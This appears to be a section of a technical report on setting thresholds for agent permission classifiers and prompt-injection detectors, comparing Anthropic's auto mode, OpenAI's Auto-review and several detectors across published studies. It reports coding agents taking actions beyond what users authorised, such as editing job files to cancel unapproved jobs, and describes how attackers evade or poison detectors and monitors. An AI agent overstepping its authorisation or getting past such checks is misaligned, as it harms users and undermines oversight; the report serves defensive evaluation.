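Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. It shared its successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mostly by giving it more context about repositories and the state of their files. Apollo then tried attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12%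 to 7%. Anthropic warns that the 7% describes attacks built to find the classifier's weaknesses, not real traffic.

Anthropic doesn't report the corresponding change in the FPR, so some of the improvement could have come from blocking more of everything, though the extra context makes a real improvement more likely. In the running example, a five-point fall in missed leaks saves $2,500 a day, the cost of 500 more false alarms. The change would therefore be worth making even if it raised the FPR by almost five percentage points.

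At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a refusal. Anthropic cites this as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't show whether the refusals were mostly correct or mostly false alarms. With an FPR of 0.4%, 10% of entirely harmless sessions would include a refusal if each had about 26 checked calls.

The least favourable results come from a test of ambiguous requests. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The user's aim was always clear, but the exact target, the scope or the level of risk often wasn't. One request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also held similar jobs the user hadn't authorised the agent to touch.

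Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would have changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode missed 115 of those 142, a false-negative rate of 81.0%, and blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions, a false-positive rate of 19.8%. Claude Opus labelled the actions, and a human checker agreed with 44 of the 50 labels they reviewed.

| Actions | Unauthorised actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
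|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| The 160 that the classifier checked | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| All actions in low-impact settings | 88.1% | 9.2% |
| All actions in high-impact settings | 74.7% | 34.8% |

The exemption for edits inside the project explains part of the miss rate. When the usual command wasn't available, the agent often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects, and auto mode never checks such edits. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions, and 51 of the 93 were unauthorised. Version control can restore the file, but it can't undo what a live system has already done in response.

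The classifier itself did no better than chance. Of the actions it checked, it blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones. At these rates, either flagging everything or flagging nothing would work at least as well, however one weighs missed unauthorised actions against false alarms. Repeated attempts at the same service restart inflated the count of false alarms, but both rates are still about 30% without the restarts.

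Auto mode was stricter where mistakes would do more damage, as the cost rule recommends, but the extra strictness affected mostly legitimate work. In high-impact settings, the share of unauthorised actions it blocked rose from 12% to 25%, while the share of authorised actions it blocked rose from 9% to 35%.

Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Their test deliberately puts authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, while Anthropic's overeager actions came from ordinary work. The test also depends on facts the classifier can't see. For example, the output of an earlier command might show that a job belongs to someone else, but Anthropic hides such output from the classifier to keep out injected text. The study covers one agent model and the April version of the classifier, before Anthropic added more context.

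In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested another kind of hidden information, the effects of the scripts a command calls. The same cleanup command might delete only temporary files in one project but the source code in another. They built 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file, and paired each with a harmless version that used the same request and command. Auto mode allowed the harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 3.9% of the harmless versions.

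The researchers' own system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated environment and records what it does. A model then decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state. The harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and Caper blocked 1.0% of their harmless twins. Both error rates were lower than auto mode's, so the gain came from better evidence rather than a different threshold. Caper also turns off outside network access during the trial run, so it can record an attempted upload before any data leaves.

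The researchers were testing their own system, and they ran auto mode with a GLM model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier. The 62.7% may not apply to Claude Code as Anthropic ships it, but no classifier can detect a danger that is absent from its input.

### How OpenAI divides the work

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs most commands inside a sandbox and needs approval only for actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that makes those approval decisions in place of the user. It approves around 99% of the actions it reviews, so at most about 1% of them can be false alarms. That limit isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because the two gates review different actions.

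The reviewer in Codex sees tool outputs as well as the user's messages and the agent's calls, and OpenAI also lets it make read-only checks. It could therefore look up who owns a job before the agent cancels it, which Anthropic's classifier can't do. But this access also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written.

A user can override a refusal, but only for one retry of the exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that class of refusal. A company could use such a policy to block exfiltration even when a user approves it, and still let users override refusals in milder classes.

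Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But Anthropic also reports that attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against its latest models with permission checks bypassed, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The result is therefore a good sign for the models but weak evidence about Anthropic's gate. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, which could change its result.

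OpenAI also monitors the coding agents its staff use. In March 2026 it reported that it sorts the monitor's alerts by severity, and that tens of millions of trajectories had produced about 1,000 moderate alerts and none in the top tier. If the total was 20 million, that is one moderate alert per 20,000 trajectories, few enough for people to read them all.

Severity tiers would let a company investigate weaker evidence when the possible harm is greater, as the cost rule recommends. The alert counts don't show whether OpenAI does this. The empty top tier doesn't give a miss rate either, because a monitor that overlooked serious cases would also leave it empty.

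Anthropic has compared manual approval with auto mode using a severity scale that runs from 0, for a reversible action in the local workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. However, users chose their own mode, and people who approve actions by hand may do so because their work is riskier. A company could assign a weight to each level of such a scale and set its thresholds accordingly, but Anthropic describes using the scale only to measure outcomes.

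### Enforcing precise rules and warning on noisy ones

A company without a large model available can still base each rule's response on its error rate. *Evaluation Results*, from an open-source project that screens coding agents, lists false alarms for four rules that the project ran on 208,127 real sessions. The rules look for suspicious sequences of actions.

| Rule | Response | Sessions flagged by mistake | FPR |
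|---|---|---|---|
| SEQ-002 | Enforce | None | 0% |
| SEQ-005 | Enforce | 1 | 0.0005% |
| SEQ-001 | Enforce | 5 | 0.0024% |
| SEQ-004 | Advise only | 32,887 | 15.8% |

Suppose 1 session in 10,000 leaks a secret, and a false alarm and a leak each cost what they do in the running example. Enforcing SEQ-001 would save money even if it caught only one leak in 40,000, while enforcing SEQ-004 would save money only if it caught more than about 16% of leaks. If each of SEQ-004's warnings instead cost five cents and each correct one averted a tenth of the loss, the rule would save money by catching 1.6% of leaks. The project gives no catch rate for any of these rules, so SEQ-004 might not reach even that. People may also stop reading its warnings, since they appear in nearly one session in six.

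The project's text screen uses both blocks and warnings. On 234 harmless samples, it blocked 3.8% and gave a warning on another 18.4%. If it had blocked every sample it flagged, it would have blocked 22.2% of them.

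## Does a threshold chosen on test data hold in deployment?

The thresholds calculated so far come from test data. They hold in deployment only if the detector's scores mean the same thing there as they did in the test, or if its ROC curve keeps its shape. New attacks or unfamiliar harmless text can change both.

### Scores that aren't probabilities

Comparing a score with p* requires calibrated scores, but released detectors' scores can be far from calibrated. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for three released prompt-injection detectors (ProtectAI-v2 and the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2) so that only 1% of harmless prompts scored above them. These thresholds were 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021. A company that instead used a threshold of 0.2, its p* for adverts, would be setting it 7 to 50 times higher.

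The larger Prompt Guard scored 535 of the 662 items in that test below 0.004, and 140 of those 535 were attacks. If its scores were probabilities, we would expect about two attacks at most.

Attacks made up 40% of the test set, so the same score would imply a different probability of attack in real traffic. Elkan's correction for the base rate helps only if the scores were accurate probabilities for some known mix of traffic. Rescaling can correct the scores for one kind of traffic, but it doesn't change how items rank, as Lan and colleagues found with the larger Prompt Guard.

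### One threshold, five test sets

Biswas kept each threshold fixed and ran the detectors on five test sets, including the one used to set the thresholds. Each cell in the table gives the share of attacks missed, then the share of harmless items flagged.

| Test set | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2, larger | Prompt Guard 2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections (used to set the threshold) | 55% / 1% | 53% / 1% | 84% / 1% |
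| Scams and misinformation hidden in documents | 65% / 40% | 22% / 15% | 90% / 3% |
| Hidden instructions that change the model's output | 69% / 40% | 69% / 15% | 97% / 3% |
| Jailbreaks | 14% / 1% | 1% / 17% | 8% / 20% |
| Harmless prompts with suspicious words | – / 46% | – / 19% | – / 13% |

The miss rate ranges from 1% to 97%. Even on the set Biswas used to choose the threshold, every detector has a miss rate above 50%. The 1% cap on false alarms also did not hold.

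A new threshold would fix some of these failures but not others. On attacks hidden in documents, ProtectAI-v2 has an area under the ROC curve of 0.42 to 0.44. It usually scores an attack lower than a harmless document, which is worse than chance, so changing the threshold would not fix this. Biswas also tested a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, by asking it whether each text contained an injection. On hidden instructions that change the output, its area under the curve was 0.91, yet it missed 80% of them because the old threshold was too high, flagging only 0.1% of harmless documents. A lower threshold would have caught many more attacks.

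Biswas describes the misses as near-certain because the missed attacks had average scores of 0.01 or less. Such low scores are largely guaranteed by the low thresholds, since an attack counts as missed only if it scores below the threshold, and the highest threshold is 0.028. Still, a team that sends only cases with middling scores to a reviewer would never review these attacks.

Biswas ran the 210 hidden injections against a language model with no other defence, and 41% worked. The injections the detectors had missed worked about as often as those they had caught, so the misses were not just weak attacks.

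### How an average hides the attacks

The team would not have caught the problem with a standard calibration check. The usual measure, pooled calibration error, groups items by score and finds the gap in each group between the average score and the actual share of attacks. It then averages those gaps, weighting larger groups more heavily. For the larger Prompt Guard on hidden scams and misinformation, the pooled error was 0.062, which looks good. On the attacks alone, where the correct score is always 1, the error was 0.907.

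The test set had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. A detector that gave every item a score of zero would have had a pooled error of 60/838, or 0.072, so 0.062 is only slightly better. If attacks made up 1 call in 10,000, the zero-score detector would still miss every attack, but its pooled error would fall to 0.0001 because missed attacks count for less in the pooled error as attacks become rarer.

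The 0.907 measures how far the attacks' scores fall short of 1. Even a perfectly calibrated detector can do badly on this measure, because it has to give the same low score to harmless calls and any attacks that look just like them. A more useful check is to count the attacks among the items scored as nearly safe, as with the 140 above, and compare that count with the number the scores predict.

### Detection rankings and false-alarm rankings

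Liu compared fifteen detectors on the kinds of text that agents read, using three benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Both include the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model, so the results were guaranteed to be harmless, then planted attacks and labelled any result that changed as injected. The third benchmark, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and answers about code.

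The table gives the share of attacks that five of the detectors caught at a 1% FPR, and the share of harmless tool outputs they flagged at their default thresholds.

| Detector | Caught, BIPIA | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Harmless flagged, AgentDojo | Harmless flagged, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
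| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. If the company chose PIGuard for exfiltration because of its BIPIA result, the company would expect to lose about $2,950 a day. If the company's traffic resembled AgentDojo instead, it would lose about $49,450 a day, almost as much as with no detector. Liu picked a new 1% threshold for each benchmark, so a badly placed threshold can't explain the difference.

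Liu compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two tests put the detectors in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. For detection, tau was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. With only fifteen detectors, 0.28 could be a weak relationship or none. For false alarms, tau between the two agent benchmarks was 0.67, which is very unlikely to be chance.

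A detector that often flags harmless tool outputs in one setting will probably do so in another. But detectors' ranking by false-positive rate (FPR) carries over better than the rates themselves. At the same threshold, Prismor's FPR rose from 6.5% in one setting to 46.2% in another. Error rates on ordinary prose don't reliably predict those on tool outputs either. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages but 30% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs.

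Training data explains much of the pattern. PIGuard's published training set includes 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. It also includes most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of text inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52% of the τ-bench attacks that were in its training set and 56% of those that weren't, so training on the wording didn't help when the attacks appeared in tool outputs. Horizon-Labs trained its detector on injections planted in documents and tool responses, and Liu found no overlap between that training data and any of the three benchmarks. A team should therefore prefer a detector whose training inputs resemble the team's own traffic, and test it on attacks from a source that the detector's developers didn't use.

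Leaving whole datasets out of training can reveal before deployment that a threshold fails on new data. *Threshold policy*, a developer's write-up of a prototype injection detector, reports that all 12 training runs produced a threshold that met a 1% FPR on validation data. None of the 12 met it on the left-out datasets, where the average FPR was 11.5%. A simpler detector kept its average FPR at 1% but caught only 6% of attacks.

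### Too few examples for each class

A threshold set for one threat class needs to be tested on examples of that class, and serious classes often have very few. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of overeager actions, but that is about nine of only 52 cases, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

This uncertainty also affects the cost ratios behind Claude Code's second stage. The 10.4-point rise in the miss rate represents about five actions. Its 95% interval is roughly 3 to 21 points, so the limit on the cost ratio for overeager actions could be anywhere from 4,000 to 27,000, with a central estimate of about 7,800. The miss rate for exfiltration is more precise, at 4.4% to 7.3%, because Anthropic tested 1,000 attempts. But those attempts were synthetic, and a different kind of attack can move the miss rate well outside that interval.

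False-positive rates are easier to measure because harmless calls are plentiful. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 harmless calls with no false alarms, or about 4,700 with one. The company handles that many calls in half a day.

Someone still has to confirm that the samples are harmless. At the best setting for adverts, the detector flags 0.24% of harmless calls. On unlabelled traffic it would flag 0.54%, because 1 call in 100 contains an advert and the detector catches 30% of those. A team that assumed all its traffic was harmless would put the FPR at 0.54%, more than twice its true value, and would raise the threshold unnecessarily.

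Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) ran short of examples in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* when they set a threshold for each kind of argument in a tool call, such as the recipient, a credential or the text of a message. They limit the share of fields that an attacker has altered and the detector lets through. With n examples, the lowest limit their method can certify is 1/(n + 1), even if the detector makes no such errors on them. They had at most 22 credential fields to calibrate on, so the lowest limit they could certify for credentials was about 4%. They would have needed about 300 to certify 1% with 95% confidence.

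Their solution is to pool credentials with recipients and commands, which gives enough examples for a 1% limit on the group. But a group limit does little to limit failures on credentials. If credentials made up one field in twenty, 20% of them could be compromised while the group stayed within its limit, because every permitted failure could be a credential. Pooling therefore works best for classes whose errors have similar consequences, and pooling exfiltration with adverts would defeat the purpose of separate thresholds.

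A company should also check what such a limit is a percentage of. Rahman and colleagues divide by all fields, including those nobody attacked. Attackers had targeted 85% to 94% of recipient fields in their benchmarks, but if leaks occurred in only 1 call in 10,000, a company with no detector would already meet a 1% limit. They also describe a version that divides by attacked fields only, but it requires a sample of attacks.

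### Guaranteeing one error rate

Some methods choose the threshold to keep either the false-alarm rate or the miss rate under a limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a monitor that scores a model's output as it appears and raises an alarm the first time its score passes the threshold. The team using the monitor decides which rate to limit. The false-alarm limit covers the whole sequence, so it already accounts for false alarms becoming more likely over a long task.

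The weaker guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples. With n harmless sequences, of which k set off an alarm at a given threshold, the method picks the most sensitive threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the limit. With 1,000 sequences and a limit of 5%, it allows 49 false alarms. The average can still hide an unlucky sample that puts the true rate above 5%. The stronger guarantee holds for all but a chosen fraction of samples, typically 5%, and requires a wider margin. An exact binomial calculation would allow 38 false alarms instead of 49.

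Both guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration data together with the future data would make no statistical difference. Each guarantee limits either false alarms or misses, but not both. With a limit on false alarms, the monitor caught nearly all harmful outputs when its scores came from a model trained for that dataset, but less than 80% when they came from a general safety classifier. With a strict limit on misses, false alarms rose. Schirmer and colleagues tested limits of 5% and above on maths solutions and harmful conversations, so their results don't show how the method would perform at the 0.24% limit that suits adverts.

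*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) measured the downside of a stricter limit on a set of emails. The method needs only clean examples. For each new email, it counts how many of 2,000 legitimate emails scored at least as high, adds one, and divides by 2,001. It flags the email if the result is at or below the limit, here 1%.

With GPT-4o as the detector, an ordinary threshold chosen on validation data had an FPR of 1.5% and caught 88.7% of malicious or unwanted emails. The guaranteed threshold had an FPR of 0.1% and caught 56.4%. The table applies these rates to the running example, assuming GPT-4o would do as well on tool calls as on emails.

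| Threshold | FPR | Attacks caught | Daily cost, class A | Daily cost, class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From validation data | 1.5% | 88.7% | $6,400 | $970 |
| Guaranteed at most 1% | 0.1% | 56.4% | $21,850 | $920 |

The guarantee saves a little money on adverts but more than triples the cost of exfiltration, so a company could reasonably want it for adverts and not for exfiltration.

The drop in detection was so large because GPT-4o gave only ten different scores. No threshold gave an FPR between 0.1% and 1.5%, so the method had to use the one at 0.1%. The usual calibration corrections can't help, because they give equal scores the same new value. Averaging three runs with some randomness produced 105 different scores, and the guaranteed threshold then caught 73.2% at an FPR of 0.5%. A fine-tuned BERT, a small language model that gave over a thousand different scores, caught 99.5% with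 the guarantee and 99.6% without it.

### Whether the guarantees survive an attacker

A limit on false alarms depends only on harmless traffic, so a new kind of injection doesn't break it. A limit on misses assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones used for calibration, and attackers have an incentive to make theirs different. For exfiltration, where misses matter most, the limit that can be guaranteed is therefore the less useful one, the limit on false alarms.

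Even the false-alarm limit can fail if harmless traffic changes. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one archive and tested it on another, its false-alarm rate was 2.1%, against a limit of 1%. If 5% of the company's harmless calls start coming from a new tool, a 1% false-alarm rate could rise to about 6% in the worst case, where the detector flags every call from that tool.

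An attacker might also tamper with the clean sample. If ten of 1,000 supposedly clean calls were planted and had very high scores, a 1% false-alarm limit would let through any attack that scored no higher than those calls.

The order of events can matter too. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested methods that limit a model's error rate on school maths problems. A standard method with a 5% limit exceeded that limit in all ten runs when the questions came in a deliberately awkward order, and its error rate reached 14.6% on another ordering. The researchers' own method, designed to keep the error rate within the limit at every point in a stream, did so in these tests, but they didn't test it on security.

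Rahman and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker that tried several injections of kinds absent from the calibration data and used the working one that was hardest to detect. A single fixed threshold let through 3.6% to 6.5% of recipient fields in altered form, against a limit of 2%, while separate thresholds for each kind of field let none through. In the main comparison, however, separate thresholds blocked or changed 31% of harmless fields, compared with 7% for a single threshold.

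A harder test removed the attacker's exact wording from the text, and the detector then performed worse than chance. With the old threshold, altered recipients that got through made up 4.8% of all recipient fields on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating on the new attacks cut the average to 0.04%, but the system then blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields, because a detector that poor can meet the limit only by blocking nearly everything. Recalibration also needs labelled examples of the new attack, and the attacker may have switched to a different one by the time they are available.

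### Setting a threshold when costs are uncertain

A team can start with a range of cost ratios for each class instead of a single figure. Suppose the company thinks a missed leak costs 3,000 to 30,000 times as much as a false alarm, with a central estimate of 10,000. The table gives the daily cost of several settings on the invented ROC curve, assuming that a false alarm costs $5 and that there is one leak attempt a day.

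| FPR for exfiltration | Ratio 3,000 | Ratio 10,000 | Ratio 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | $15,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| 3.0% (best for 3,000) | $9,060 | $26,740 | $77,240 |
| 13.4% (best for 10,000) | $11,660 | $23,250 | $56,370 |
| 21% | $14,520 | $23,900 | $50,720 |
| 52.8% (best for 30,000) | $28,200 | $32,400 | $44,380 |

The extreme settings are risky. A false-positive rate of 3% costs about $33,000 a day more than necessary if leaks are as bad as the company fears, and a rate of 52.8% costs nearly twice as much as having no detector if they aren't. The central setting never costs more than about $12,000 a day above the best setting.

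If the company thinks the three ratios are equally likely, the best setting is about 21%. Expected cost depends on the average ratio, which is about 14,300 here because the high estimate raises it above the central estimate. Uncertainty about a severe loss is therefore a modest reason to accept more false alarms. But moving from 13.4% to 21% saves only about $700 a day, so a company that doubts the $5 figure could reasonably stay at 13.4%.

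The same check shows whether separate thresholds are worthwhile. If the cost ratio for adverts could be three times higher or lower than the estimate of four, the best FPR for adverts lies between 0.06% and 0.96%. That whole range is below the range for exfiltration, which starts at 3%, so the company can set the two thresholds far apart without knowing the exact costs. The base rate is a bigger worry because if leaks were ten times rarer than assumed, the best FPR for exfiltration at the central cost ratio would be 0.75%, which is inside the range for adverts.

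The next step is a shadow run, in which the detector scores real traffic but nothing acts on its flags. This measures the false-positive rate at every threshold on the company's own tool outputs. For adverts, the best setting produces about 24 false alarms a day, so an estimate of that rate from one day could easily be off by 40%. Two weeks of data would reduce the likely error to about 11%. Waiting that long would give up roughly $6,700 in savings, which seems acceptable.

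For exfiltration, the same two-week shadow run would forgo about $375,000. The company doesn't need to run it that long, because one day of traffic is enough to estimate an FPR of 13.4% to within about 0.7 percentage points. It should switch on a provisional threshold after a day and use later shadow runs only to compare alternatives. These error estimates assume that flags are independent and that someone checks a sample of them. If flags are clustered, the company would need a longer run.

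A shadow run will contain very few real leaks, so the team has to estimate the detection rate another way. It can plant attacks in copies of its own tool outputs, as Liu did with the benchmarks, and have people who know how the detector works try to evade it. It can then choose a threshold for each class with enough examples and group each remaining class with others that could do similar harm.

### Revising it

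Bista and colleagues recommend finishing the detector, freezing it, calibrating it on fresh legitimate examples, and only then deploying it. They suggest at least 1,000 examples, because with 100 the false-positive rate varied widely from one sample to the next. Any later change to the detector requires repeating the last three steps.

Small changes to a system's input can greatly change its error rate. Sheltron takes a label for the type of text it is reading, and when Liu changed that label from "other" to "tool result", Sheltron's false-positive rate on τ-bench fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in a system that answers questions only when it is confident enough. A new prompt that asked the model to reason first raised the error rate to 20.3%, above the 10% limit. Recalibrating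 on a few hundred labelled examples lowered it to 6.7%.

Replacing the model behind a detector can also change the detection and false-alarm rates that a threshold produces. In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gosmar and Dahl (2026) gave two models the same prompt and thresholds. Gemma 4 caught 85% of attacks with a false-positive rate (FPR) of 9.8%, while Qwen3 caught 40% with an FPR of 1.6%. Lowering Qwen3's thresholds by 40% raised its detection rate to 69% and its FPR to 4.1%. A company that switched from Gemma 4 to Qwen3 without changing its thresholds would have lost about half its detection and seen no error message. All the messages were synthetic and came from one collection, so the new thresholds might not hold on real traffic.

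The choice of examples for recalibration can also bias the threshold. Suppose the company caps the FPR at 1% and recalibrates each month on calls that the detector let through, since those are the easiest to label as clean. The sample then excludes the harmless calls with the highest scores, so a threshold that flags 1% of the sample would flag about 2% of all harmless calls. After five rounds, the true FPR would be nearly 6%. The team can avoid this by including flagged calls that a reviewer has properly checked and found harmless.

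Between recalibrations, a sudden change in the share of calls flagged is an easy-to-monitor sign that traffic has changed. Monitoring this share won't reveal a new attack that scores low, so the team also needs to audit unflagged calls and test the detector regularly with new attacks.

How much recalibration helps depends on what has gone wrong. If all the scores fell, so that the exfiltration threshold flagged 1% of harmless calls instead of 13.4%, the company's daily cost would rise from $23,250 to $30,590, and resetting the threshold would recover the whole difference. But if attackers found wording that halved the detection rate at every threshold, the cost would rise to about $39,970, and the best new threshold would recover only about $1,200 of the $16,700 increase. The company would then need a better detector or a control that doesn't depend on one, such as a rule that blocks all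 uploads to unknown destinations.
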